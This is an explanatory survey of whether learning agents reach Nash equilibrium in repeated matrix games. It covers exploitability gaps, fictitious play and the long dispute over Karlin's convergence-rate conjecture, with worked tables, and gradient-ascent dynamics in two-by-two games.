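# Do learning agents reach Nash equilibrium in repeated games? Limit proofs, experiments and finite-time guarantees

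## Repeated matrix games, learning agents and what convergence means

The theory of learning in games studies players who play the same game many times and adjust their behaviour in response to past play. The players may be firms, people or, in most of the recent literature, computer programs. A central question is whether they end up in a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The idea of equilibrium as the resting point of an adjustment process is older than Nash. In 1838 the French economist Augustin Cournot analysed firms that each set their output as the best reply to their rivals' output.

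John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. His theorem does not provide a procedure by which players who don't know one another's payoffs could reach an equilibrium. More than fifty years later, *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) still described simple rules that always lead to equilibrium as hard to find. The question also matters in practice. Methods that compute equilibria by having a program play against itself underlie the superhuman systems for Go and poker, as *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out.

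### The stage game and its equilibria

The stage game is the one-round game that the players repeat. The players simultaneously choose actions, each from a finite list, and the combination of actions determines everyone's payoff. With two players, the payoffs fit into a table, hence the name matrix game. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one of them. A best response is a strategy that earns the highest expected payoff against given strategies of the other players. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Computer science has other names for these terms, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses "agent" for player, "policy" for strategy and "reward" for payoff.

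How hard an equilibrium is to learn depends a good deal on how the players' payoffs are related. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The row player, whose payoff is listed first in each cell, wins if the coins match.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, since whoever is losing would gain by switching. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads half the time.

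In a coordination game the players want the same thing.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

It is a potential game, meaning that a single function of the joint action, the potential, changes by exactly as much as the payoff of any player who switches alone. Here the potential is the shared payoff. If players take turns and switch only when doing so raises their payoff, each switch raises the potential, and they stop at a pure equilibrium when neither can raise it further alone. The difficulty is that the game has several equilibria: both play A, both play B, or both toss a fair coin, which gives each of them an expected payoff of only 5.

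General-sum games can have any payoffs, so they include the two classes above as special cases. Matching pennies becomes a general-sum game in neither class if we raise only the row player's payoff when both players show heads.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 3, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs no longer sum to zero, and the game has no potential because profitable switches still form a cycle. In equilibrium the row player shows heads half the time, as before, but the column player must now show heads with probability 1/3, which makes the row player indifferent between its two actions. The column player's equilibrium strategy has changed even though its own payoffs have not, because that strategy depends on one of the row player's payoffs, which the column player may have no way of knowing. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum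 Uncoupled Learning* (2026), a paper on quantum learning rules, traces a well-known impossibility theorem, discussed in a later section, to the same dependence.

Algorithms usually aim at an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing its strategy alone. One reason is that with three or more players, the exact equilibrium probabilities can be irrational numbers. However, an ε-equilibrium can be far from any true equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues give a two-by-two game whose only Nash equilibrium gives both players a payoff of 100, while another pair of actions gives both a payoff of 1 and is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 1.

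A correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions. If a mediator draws a joint action from it and tells each player only their own action, no player can gain by deviating alone. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are drawn independently. The larger set of correlated equilibria is easier for learners to reach.

The repeated game also has its own equilibria, in which players condition their actions on earlier rounds, but "equilibrium" here means an equilibrium of the stage game unless stated otherwise.

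### The exploitability gap

In zero-sum games, the exploitability gap measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, note that it is zero if and only if the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Other papers call it the duality gap.

Suppose the row player in matching pennies shows heads with probability p and the column player with probability q. The row player's expected payoff is the chance of a match minus the chance of a mismatch, which works out as (2p−1)(2q−1), and the column player's is the negative of that. A best response earns the row player |2q−1|: it shows heads if q is above one half and tails if q is below. By the same reasoning a best response earns the column player |2p−1|. To get the gains we subtract the current payoffs, but these cancel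 when we add the two players together, so

gap = |2p−1| + |2q−1|.

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the gap is 0.2. All of it comes from the column player, who could raise its expected payoff from 0 to 0.2 by always showing tails. The row player can gain nothing, because heads and tails both have an expected payoff of 0 when q = 0.5.

So the player who is off its equilibrium strategy has no incentive to correct it, and as long as the opponent keeps to exactly one half, the player can't tell from its rewards which way to correct. Fiegel and colleagues use this observation to derive their lower bound on the speed of learning.

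### What a learner does and what it sees

In each round, a learning agent draws an action from its current mixed strategy, observes something about the outcome, and feeds that observation into an update rule that produces its strategy for the next round. Algorithms differ in their update rules and in what they assume the agent observes, and results for one kind of feedback often do not hold for another.

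Take a row player in matching pennies whose opponent currently shows heads with probability 0.8, and suppose that in this round the row player shows tails and the opponent heads. Under full-information feedback the row player learns the expected payoff of each of its actions against the opponent's current strategy, here 0.6 for heads and −0.6 for tails. If it observes actions, it sees that the opponent showed heads, and from its own payoff table it can work out that heads would have earned 1. That is a noisy version of the same information. Under bandit feedback it sees a reward of −1 and nothing else. (The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a gambler's problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown odds.)

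Another restriction is that a learning rule be uncoupled, meaning that it does not depend on the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell introduced this condition for continuous-time processes in *Uncoupled Dynamics* and applied it to play in rounds in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (2006), where everyone sees everyone's actions but each player knows only its own payoff function. A player then cannot recognise an equilibrium alone, because it can check only whether its own strategy is a best response. Without the condition the problem would be almost trivial because, as Foster and Young remark, one could tailor a rule to each game, and little would remain except choosing an equilibrium. Foster and Young's own rules meet a stricter condition, being radically uncoupled, which means that they depend on neither the opponent's payoffs nor its actions, so a player need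 not even know it has an opponent.

The terms vary from paper to paper. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, and *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) use "completely uncoupled" for what Foster and Young call "radically uncoupled". Fiegel and colleagues, like several other recent papers on bandit feedback, call it just "uncoupled". Tim Roughgarden's lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), use "uncoupled" even for players who may see each other's entire mixed strategies after every round. The distinction matters because the lower bound of Fiegel and colleagues holds only if players cannot see each other's actions. If they could, they could estimate every entry of the payoff matrix and play the equilibrium of the estimated game.

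### Why the environment moves

The payoff matrix stays the same from round to round, but each learner's environment changes because the other learners are part of it. In matching pennies, a row player who always shows heads earns an average of 0.6 a round while the opponent shows heads 80 per cent of the time, but −0.6 once the opponent has learned to show tails 80 per cent of the time. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes this point in general form and concludes that the convergence guarantees of ordinary reinforcement learning no longer apply, because they assume an environment with fixed dynamics.

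The problem gets worse when both players adapt. When the row player shifts towards tails, the column player's best response changes, and the column player's reply then changes what is best for the row player, so their strategies can cycle. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a paper on multi-agent reinforcement learning, this effect is stronger when agents know less about each other's policies. Radically uncoupled learners would then be the most affected.

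Because the environment is not fixed, there is no fixed optimum to compare a learner with, so researchers often use regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by playing its best single action in every past round. Albrecht and colleagues give an example of ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player scores −21 but would have scored −15 by always defecting, so its regret is 6. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, which drives its average regret per round to zero or below.

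### Average play and actual play

"Converges to Nash equilibrium" can mean quite different things, depending partly on which strategies converge. Suppose both players in matching pennies follow a crude rule and play the best response to the other's last move. Starting from heads against heads, the column player switches to tails, the row player switches to match, the column player switches back to heads, the row player matches again, and the cycle repeats.

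| Round | Row | Column | Gap of the strategies in this round | Gap of the averages so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Tails | Tails | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Tails | Heads | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | Heads | Heads | 2 | 0.4 |
| 101 | Heads | Heads | 2 | 0.02 |

After T rounds, the gap of the players' average strategies is at most 2/T, but the gap of the strategies in use is 2 in every round, the largest possible value. This is average-iterate convergence without last-iterate convergence, which requires the strategies in use to approach equilibrium.

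Better algorithms than this one have the same problem. Talebi ran regret matching on matching pennies. Under this rule, players switch to actions they regret not having played. Action frequencies over the whole history settled down, as theory predicts, but frequencies over a moving window of 200 rounds remained unstable.

Cai and colleagues show that in zero-sum games the gap of the players' average strategies equals their summed regrets divided by T, so these strategies approach equilibrium whenever both players' average regret vanishes. Someone who wants to compute an equilibrium can therefore run the process and keep only the average, even if play cycles. This can be difficult in practice when the policies are neural networks because, as Fiegel and colleagues observe, it is unclear how to average them.

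Outside zero-sum games, average strategies can be misleading. If two players use the same best-response rule in the coordination game and start with A against B, both switch actions every round, so they never match and always earn 0. Yet each plays A half the time, so their average strategies form the mixed equilibrium, in which they would earn 5 on average.

### In the limit or within T rounds

"Convergence" is also ambiguous about time. An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that play approaches equilibrium as the number of rounds goes to infinity, so a learner with this guarantee may still behave in any way for the first billion rounds. Albrecht and colleagues use asymptotic convergence as their main theoretical criterion and acknowledge that it leaves open how the agents perform at any finite stage of learning.

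A finite-time guarantee bounds the distance from equilibrium after T rounds, for every T. Cai and colleagues use a version for the last iterate, in which the strategies in round T always form an f(T)-equilibrium for some decreasing function f. The number of rounds needed depends heavily on how fast f decreases. Ignoring constants, a gap that shrinks like 1/√T falls to 0.01 after 10⁴ rounds. With the fourth root of T it takes 10⁸ rounds, and with the eighth root 10¹⁶. All three rates occur in the literature on zero-sum games with bandit feedback.

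Such bounds also come with qualifications. Some hold only for a number of rounds chosen in advance. Cai and colleagues explain that this is a much weaker property, because one could run any no-regret algorithm for T−1 rounds, play the average in round T, and call the result last-iterate convergence. Some bounds contain a constant that depends on the payoffs and may be very large for certain games. When players randomise, a bound may hold on average over many runs or with high probability in a single run. Foster and Young's main theorem is also probabilistic, but asymptotic: at every sufficiently late time, play is an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1−ε. Play may still occasionally leave ε-equilibrium and have to return to it.

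Simulations show what happens within a finite number of rounds, but only for the games and settings researchers have tested. Researchers usually plot rewards, and Albrecht and colleagues caution that rewards can level off even when the strategies don't meet any definition of convergence. In the matching pennies cycle, for example, each player's average payoff settles at zero, the equilibrium value, while the players' strategies are as far from equilibrium as they can be.

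### Against copies and against others

Both players in these examples follow the same rule, a setting called self-play that most convergence theorems assume. Albrecht and colleagues use the term mixed play for agents with different algorithms, and behaviour in self-play can be a poor guide to behaviour in mixed play. In matching pennies, the crude rule has the row player copy the column player's last action. If both players use the rule, their regrets never add up to more than 2. But an opponent who alternates between heads and tails beats the copying player in every round after the first, and the copying player's regret then grows by about one per round.

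No-regret algorithms protect a learner even when an adversary picks the payoffs. Cai and colleagues recall the classic result that such a learner can keep its regret over T rounds to the order of √T, and that no algorithm can improve on that order. This guarantee is about payoffs, and pursuing a high payoff may lead a learner away from equilibrium. Against an opponent who shows heads in every round, a good learner playing as the row player ends up always showing heads too. It then wins 1 per round, whereas the equilibrium strategy would have averaged 0, and the exploitability gap is 2.

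## Fictitious play: a limit proof from 1951 and the long dispute over its speed

Fictitious play is the oldest learning rule in this literature, and researchers are still working out how fast it converges. George Brown proposed it around 1950 as an iterative method for solving zero-sum games. In the first round, each player picks any action. In every later round, each player treats the frequencies of the opponent's past actions as the opponent's mixed strategy and plays a best response to it. The name comes from Brown's idea of a player imagining the rounds, but the rule works equally well when players actually play them.

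### The rule and Robinson's theorem

The rule is easier to analyse in an equivalent form. For each of its actions, a player keeps a running total of what that action would have earned against everything the opponent has played, and it plays the action with the highest total. Computer scientists call this "follow the leader". The rule is uncoupled, but a player has to know its own payoffs and see the opponent's actions.

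The rule is deterministic except when there are ties, so an opponent who knows it can predict the next action. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* that the worst-case regret of follow the leader grows linearly with the number of rounds. Follow the leader is therefore not a no-regret algorithm, and the usual argument for average-iterate convergence does not apply to it.

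In self-play the rule does much better. In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that if both players use fictitious play in a finite zero-sum game, the exploitability gap of their average strategies goes to zero, whatever their opening actions and however they break ties. Her proof is an induction that removes one row or column of the payoff matrix at a time. The theorem states only a limit, but Daskalakis and Pan (2014) note in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* that working through the induction also yields a rate. In a game with m actions for one player and n for the other, the gap after t rounds is at most a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2)).

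That exponent is 1/2 for a two-by-two game, 1/4 for a three-by-three game and 1/18 for a ten-by-ten game. The constant is also large. *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, 2013) reports that it contains a factor of 2^(m+n) times the largest payoff. For rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, this gives a bound of 64/t^(1/4), which takes about 170 billion rounds to fall to 0.1.

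### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

The true figure for rock-paper-scissors is about 200 rounds. Wang (2025) works out the whole sequence of play in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*. The game is the same for both players, so if they start with the same action and break ties the same way, they choose the same action in every round. In this example, both start with rock and break ties in favour of rock, then paper, then scissors.

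| Rounds | Both play | Totals for rock, paper, scissors after the run | Gap of the average strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 0, 1, −1 | 2 |
| 2–4 | Paper | −3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 5–9 | Scissors | 2, −4, 2 | 0.44 |
| 10–16 | Rock | 2, 3, −5 | 0.38 |
| 17–25 | Paper | −7, 3, 4 | 0.32 |
| 26–36 | Scissors | 4, −8, 4 | 0.22 |

The two average strategies are identical, so they earn zero against each other. Each player's best response would have earned the highest total divided by t, so the gap is twice that amount.

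The totals also show why the runs get longer. After round 9, rock and scissors are tied for the lead at 2, and paper is at −4. Each further round of rock against rock leaves rock's total unchanged and adds 1 to paper's, so paper draws level after six rounds and overtakes rock after seven. By then scissors has fallen to −5, so the next run lasts nine rounds, and each later run is two rounds longer than the one before.

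After t = 9k² rounds, the players have played rock 3k²−2k times, paper 3k² times and scissors 3k²+2k times. The highest total is 2k, so the gap is 4k/(9k²), or 4/(9k). At t = 900, where k is 10, the counts are 280, 300 and 320 and the gap is about 0.044. In terms of t, the gap is 4/(3√t), so it shrinks like t^(−1/2).

The rate depends on how quickly the highest total grows. That total rises by about two thirds per switch on average, and because the runs lengthen steadily, there are only about √t switches in t rounds.

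These results concern average strategies. In each round, both players play the same pure action, and around round 900 they repeat one action for about 60 rounds at a time. The gap for the strategies they actually play is 2 in every round, as it was for the crude best-response rule in matching pennies.

### Karlin's conjecture and its refutation

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play achieves the t^(−1/2) rate in every zero-sum game. This would be the best possible general rate, since Brandt and colleagues report that fictitious play can do no better in matching pennies. Daskalakis and Pan list some reasons to believe the conjecture. No-regret algorithms typically converge at that rate, including a close relative of fictitious play that adds random noise to the totals. A continuous-time version of fictitious play converges faster, with a gap that shrinks like 1/t.

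Daskalakis and Pan's own simulations of fictitious play, with random tie-breaking on matrices with random entries, also suggested Karlin's rate. For more than fifty years, nobody improved on the rate from Robinson's proof or found a game in which fictitious play converged more slowly than Karlin had predicted.

In the counterexample that Daskalakis and Pan published in 2014, both players choose a number from 1 to n, and the column player pays the row player 1 if the numbers match. Ties between actions are frequent. Karlin's formulation allowed players to break them in any way, and Daskalakis and Pan broke them so as to keep the gap large.

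For two actions, they gave a sequence with a gap of order t^(−1/2). For three actions, the row player first repeats action 3 while the column player uses only actions 1 and 2, until the row player's three totals are equal. Both players can then follow the two-action sequence on actions 1 and 2, and the difference between the highest and lowest totals grows as much as it would in the two-action game. Repeating these two steps gives a gap of order t^(−1/3), and the same nesting gives t^(−1/n) for n actions.

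This disproved what Daskalakis and Pan call the strong conjecture, but the slow convergence came entirely from how ties were broken. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved in 2021 that if each player breaks ties by a fixed order of priority, fictitious play converges in the same game at a rate of t^(−1/2). Karlin's conjecture could therefore still be true for any sensible tie-breaking rule.

In 2025 Wang gave a counterexample, a ten-by-ten game with a gap of order t^(−1/3) in which no ties occur after the first round. Nine of the actions form three groups, each a copy of rock-paper-scissors. The tenth is played only in the first round and sets the starting totals. Payoffs between the groups are smaller than 0.1 and are cyclic. While both players use group 1, the totals in group 2 rise slowly and those in group 3 fall. When the totals in group 2 overtake those in group 1, play moves to group 2,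 then to group 3, and then back to group 1.

While a group is not in use, the small payoffs between groups also change the totals within it. By the time play returns to that group, these changes have moved it back to an earlier point in the rock-paper-scissors sequence, where runs are shorter. Switches then happen more often than in the ordinary game, and the highest total grows faster.

In Wang's formulas, phase k lasts on the order of k² rounds and raises the highest total by about 4k. After k phases, t is about 36k³ and the highest total is about 2k². The gap is twice that total divided by t, which is about 1/(9k), or roughly 0.37·t^(−1/3). In Wang's simulation, the gap falls as about 0.36·t^(−1/3).

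In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono extended this to every exponent 1/k, where k is a whole number of at least 2 (*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*). For each k they constructed a game with (k+1)²−5 actions per player and a gap of order t^(−1/k), again without ties after a prescribed opening move. So no single positive exponent holds for all zero-sum games.

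The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and enlarges the game in steps. Each step keeps the existing payoffs and adds one "endpoint" action and two groups of "reset" actions. Play first follows the smaller game's sequence for a long stretch, during which the added actions' totals stay below the leader's. The endpoint action then becomes the best response for one round, and play moves to the reset actions. After the reset actions have been played, the old actions' totals have the same differences as at an earlier point, but all of them are higher. Play then repeats much of the old stretch from this higher level. Each enlargement lowers the exponent from 1/k to 1/(k+1).

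Abernethy and colleagues developed the games and proofs in exchanges with ChatGPT and Gemini models. The models first produced a game with rate t^(−1/4) and then helped with the general family. ChatGPT also helped formalise the result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A team at Google obtained a similar result with an internal Gemini model.

### What the exponents mean in rounds

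Ignoring constants, a gap that shrinks like t^(−1/k) reaches 0.1 after 10^k rounds.

| Rate | Where it arises | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t^(−1/2) | Rock-paper-scissors, and every zero-sum game if Karlin had been right | 10² | 10⁴ |
| t^(−1/3) | Wang's ten-by-ten game | 10³ | 10⁶ |
| t^(−1/4) | The 20-by-20 game of Abernethy and colleagues | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
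| t^(−1/10) | Ten-by-ten matching game of Daskalakis and Pan, with ties broken adversarially | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| t^(−1/18) | Robinson's guarantee for any ten-by-ten game | 10¹⁸ | 10³⁶ |

For the newest games, however, the constants matter more than the exponents. Abernethy and colleagues calculate that the first full phase of their 20-by-20 game takes about 10⁶⁷ rounds. In the 11-by-11 game, the payoffs that matter after the opening move range in size from about 7.5 down to 9 × 10⁻²⁴, and ordinary computer arithmetic would soon round away the differences that decide which action is best. To make simulation possible, they used exact whole-number arithmetic and verified huge blocks of rounds at once. Their 20-by-20 run covers more than 10⁸⁸ rounds, and at the end the gap agrees with the predicted curve to about two parts in a hundred billion.

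An ordinary simulation would never have revealed these rates. The earlier simulations may well have been accurate for the kinds of games they sampled, but generalizing from those games to all games was a mistake. Whether Karlin's rate holds for random payoff matrices is still an open question, according to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026).

Researchers have proved the t^(−1/2) rate for a few classes of games. Robinson's bound gives it for every two-by-two zero-sum game. The 2021 theorem covers games in which the row player earns a positive amount for matching the column player's action and zero otherwise. The amount can differ from action to action, but each player must break ties in a fixed order.

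Lazarsfeld and colleagues added generalised rock-paper-scissors, in which any number of actions are arranged in a circle. Each action beats one neighbour and loses to the other, and the stakes can differ from pair to pair. Their proof allows any tie-breaking rule, but both players must use the same one and start from the same strategy. As in the ordinary game, play goes round the circle in a regular order, and this limits how fast the highest total can grow. Nobody has yet characterised the games with Karlin's rate. It is also unknown whether, without ties, the exponent can shrink as fast as Robinson's bound allows, which is like 1/n for n actions. The exponents of Abernethy and colleagues shrink like 1/√n.

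### Small gaps without settled strategies

These rates all describe the exploitability gap, which can be very small while the players are still far from equilibrium play. Brandt and colleagues show this with a three-action zero-sum game. The table gives the row player's payoffs, where ε is a small positive number.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | −ε |
| B | 1 | 0 | −ε |
| C | ε | ε | 0 |

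In the only equilibrium, both players choose C. Suppose both start with A. The totals are then 0 for A, 1 for B and ε for C, so both switch to B. Each round in which both play B adds nothing to B's total and ε to C's, so C needs about 1/ε rounds to catch up. With ε = 1/1024, neither player plays C in the first 1,024 rounds. Yet the highest total never exceeds 1 during that time, so the gap after 1,000 rounds is only 0.002.

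Writing down ε = 2^(−k) takes only about k binary digits, so the wait grows exponentially with the length of the game's description. Brandt and colleagues also find exponential waits in games whose only payoffs are −1, 0 and 1, though that result requires ties to be broken in the worst possible way. These results don't contradict Karlin's conjecture, because the gap in these games shrinks toward zero quickly.

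Average strategies may also fail to settle at all. Robinson's theorem implies that they approach the set of equilibria, and when that set contains more than one point, they can keep moving around inside it. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves that in certain games they must. The theorem has four conditions:

- Neither player has a strictly dominated action, meaning one that some other strategy beats whatever the opponent does.
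- The equilibrium strategies of one player fill a region of positive measure in the space of its mixed strategies.
- Every strategy in that region gives positive probability to all of the player's actions.
- The player's average strategy does not start inside the region, which is automatic when the player starts without a history.

Under these conditions, that player's average strategy cannot converge to a single point, whatever the tie-breaking rule. The paper's smallest example has two rows and three columns, and the table again gives the row player's payoffs.

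| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

In equilibrium, the column player always plays Right, and the row player can play Top with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. While the row player's past frequency of Top is strictly between those limits, the column player's best response is Right. Each play of Right adds 1/4 to the totals for both of the row player's actions, so the action with the higher total stays ahead and the row player repeats it until the frequency of Top leaves the interval. The column player then switches to Left or Middle, which eventually makes the row player switch actions.

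To raise the frequency of Top from 1/4 to 3/4, the row player must choose Top for twice as many rounds as it has already played. The swings therefore take longer and longer but don't get smaller. In Moon's simulation, they continue through 10,000 rounds.

The theorem does not apply to games with a unique equilibrium. These include rock-paper-scissors and, with probability one, games whose payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. But games with whole-number or otherwise structured payoffs can meet the theorem's conditions. Moon observes that in games that meet them, a player who waits for its own frequencies to settle before declaring that it has learned the equilibrium will never declare it.

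### Choosing the step greedily

After t rounds, ordinary fictitious play moves the average strategy a fraction 1/(t+1) of the way towards the current best response. Markakis and Santorinaios instead choose the fraction that makes the gap smallest, but a fully greedy version of this rule can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start from rock, the first step takes each of them to one third rock and two thirds paper. Paper and scissors are then equally good responses, and if both players choose paper, no step towards it reduces the gap. Markakis and Santorinaios therefore require every step to be at least some small number δ, and call the result almost greedy fictitious play.

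Their theorem gives a gap of order 1/(κT) after T steps, down to a floor of order √(δ/κ), where κ is a constant that depends on the game. They could not bound κ. They define it as the largest ratio of the best action's advantage over the next best to the size of the gap, but the proof requires a positive lower bound on this ratio. When two actions are nearly tied, the ratio can be arbitrarily close to zero.

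The experiments are more convincing. On a random 50-by-50 game, ordinary fictitious play took about 195 seconds to reach a gap of 10⁻⁴, and the almost greedy version took just over four seconds. In random games with n actions per player, the gap fell roughly like n/T. But both players must use the same step size, and choosing it requires knowing both of their strategies, so the method suits computing an equilibrium better than modelling two independent learners. Algorithms covered in a later section have firmer guarantees at comparable or better rates.

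### Beyond zero-sum games

Outside zero-sum games, fictitious play need not converge even on average. Lloyd Shapley showed this in 1964 with a variant of rock-paper-scissors.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Middle | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Bottom | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

In equilibrium both players choose each action with probability 1/3 and earn 1 on average. Suppose they start with Top against Centre, where the column player earns only 1. It would earn 2 by playing Right against Top, so it switches. The row player now earns 1 and eventually switches to Middle, the column player replies with Left, and so on through the six cells off the diagonal.

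If ties go to the action listed first, the first five runs last 1, 3, 8, 22 and 57 rounds. Each run is more than twice as long as the one before, with the fifth accounting for 57 of the first 91 rounds, so the frequencies swing back and forth forever. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, each run is only two rounds longer than the last, so any single run becomes a negligible part of the history and the frequencies settle down. The swings do not hurt the players, who each earn 1 or 2 in every round.

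According to Brandt and colleagues, Shapley argued that fictitious play can fail only in games that combine coordination with competition. In this game, both players want to avoid the diagonal, but they disagree about who should get the payoff of 2. The classes of games in which fictitious play is known to converge fit this view. They include zero-sum games, potential games (for which Monderer and Shapley proved convergence in 1996), and games that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated actions.

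In 2005, Ulrich Berger proved that fictitious play also converges in games where one player has two actions and the other has any number. The theorem excludes degenerate games, in which some strategy has more best responses than actions played with positive probability. The exclusion matters because, as Moon notes, fictitious play fails to converge in some two-by-two games under some tie-breaking rules.

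In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023) restate the theorem for potential games as a guarantee that, from some round T* onwards, the average strategies approach an equilibrium at rate 1/t. The theorem puts no bound on T*, so it is a pure limit result despite the stated rate.

Panageas and colleagues show that T* can be enormous even when two players receive identical payoffs and their game has a single equilibrium. This is the shared payoff in their six-action example.

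| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positive payoffs form a spiral from the bottom left corner to the 11 near the centre, which is the equilibrium. If the players started in that corner and took turns best-responding to each other's current action, they would reach the 11 in ten switches. Fictitious play follows the same spiral, but at each turn an action with a total of zero must overtake one that has been accumulating payoff for a long time. When the players are at the 3 in the top right corner, for example, row 5 gains 4 per round and row 1 gains 3, so row 5 makes up only 1 per round. Further in, the payoffs are larger while the difference between neighbours is still 1, so catching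 up takes longer and longer.

With n actions, play that starts from that corner needs at least on the order of 4ⁿ((n/2−2)!)⁴ rounds to get close to equilibrium, however the players break ties. Ignoring constants, that is about 1.4 billion rounds for ten actions and 3 × 10³⁰ for twenty. Starting from a random cell divides the bound on the expected number of rounds by only n².

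## Gradient learners: proofs for two actions, simulations for more

Fictitious play uses a pure strategy in every round, so its strategies cannot converge to a mixed equilibrium. A gradient learner keeps a mixed strategy and shifts it slightly each round in the direction that would raise its expected payoff against the opponent's current strategy. This makes last-iterate convergence to a mixed equilibrium possible, although the simplest version does not achieve it. Gradient methods also appeal to computer scientists because a program can follow a gradient in problems too large to compute a best response.

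### Gradient ascent as a linear system

In 2000, Singh, Kearns and Mansour, in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, analysed the smallest case, two players with two actions each. Let p be the probability that the row player chooses its first action and q the same for the column player. Write r₁₂ for the row player's payoff when it plays its first action against the column player's second, and c₁₂ for the column player's payoff in that cell. The row player's expected payoff is linear in p, with slope uq + b, where

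u = r₁₁ − r₁₂ − r₂₁ + r₂₂ and b = r₁₂ − r₂₂.

The column player's slope is u′p + b′, where

u′ = c₁₁ − c₁₂ − c₂₁ + c₂₂ and b′ = c₂₁ − c₂₂.

In each round, both players simultaneously add a step size η times their slope to their own probability:

p ← p + η(uq + b), q ← q + η(u′p + b′).

If a step would take a probability below 0 or above 1, the player stops at the boundary. The rule needs full-information feedback, but it is uncoupled, since each slope involves only the player's own payoffs.

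Singh and colleagues then let η shrink to zero, so that p and q move continuously. This version is called infinitesimal gradient ascent, or IGA. Both slopes are zero at a single point, the centre, where p = −b′/u′ and q = −b/u (unless u or u′ is zero). If x and y are the distances of p and q from the centre, the system becomes

dx/dt = uy, dy/dt = u′x.

Its eigenvalues λ satisfy λ² = uu′, so the sign of uu′ determines how play moves.

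If uu′ = 0, at least one player's slope does not depend on the opponent's strategy. That player moves to a pure strategy, after which the other player's slope is also constant, so the other player moves to a pure strategy too.

If uu′ > 0, one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative. In the coordination game with payoffs of 10, u and u′ are both 20 and the centre is the mixed equilibrium. The sum x + y grows exponentially while x − y shrinks. If play starts with p + q above 1, both players end up choosing A, and if it starts below 1, both end up choosing B. Play converges to the mixed equilibrium only if it starts with p + q = 1.

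If uu′ < 0, the eigenvalues are imaginary and play moves around the centre in an ellipse. When the centre lies outside the square of possible strategies, or on its edge, the boundary interrupts this motion and play comes to rest at an equilibrium. When the centre lies inside the square, play never settles unless it starts at the centre. A path that starts far from the centre runs into an edge, follows it, and eventually joins the largest ellipse that fits in the square.

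Matching pennies belongs to this last group, with u = 4 and u′ = −4, and its ellipses are circles. On the largest circle, which has radius 1/2, the exploitability gap oscillates between 1 and 1.41 forever.

Singh and colleagues proved that in all these cases either the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or the players' average payoffs converge to the payoffs of one. The average payoffs converge on an ellipse because the row player's payoff equals its equilibrium payoff plus a multiple of y and a multiple of xy. There, x and y are a sine and a cosine, so y and xy both average to zero over a full orbit. Bowling (2003), in *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations*, calls convergence of average payoffs rather weak, since a player's expected payoff at any moment can still be very poor.

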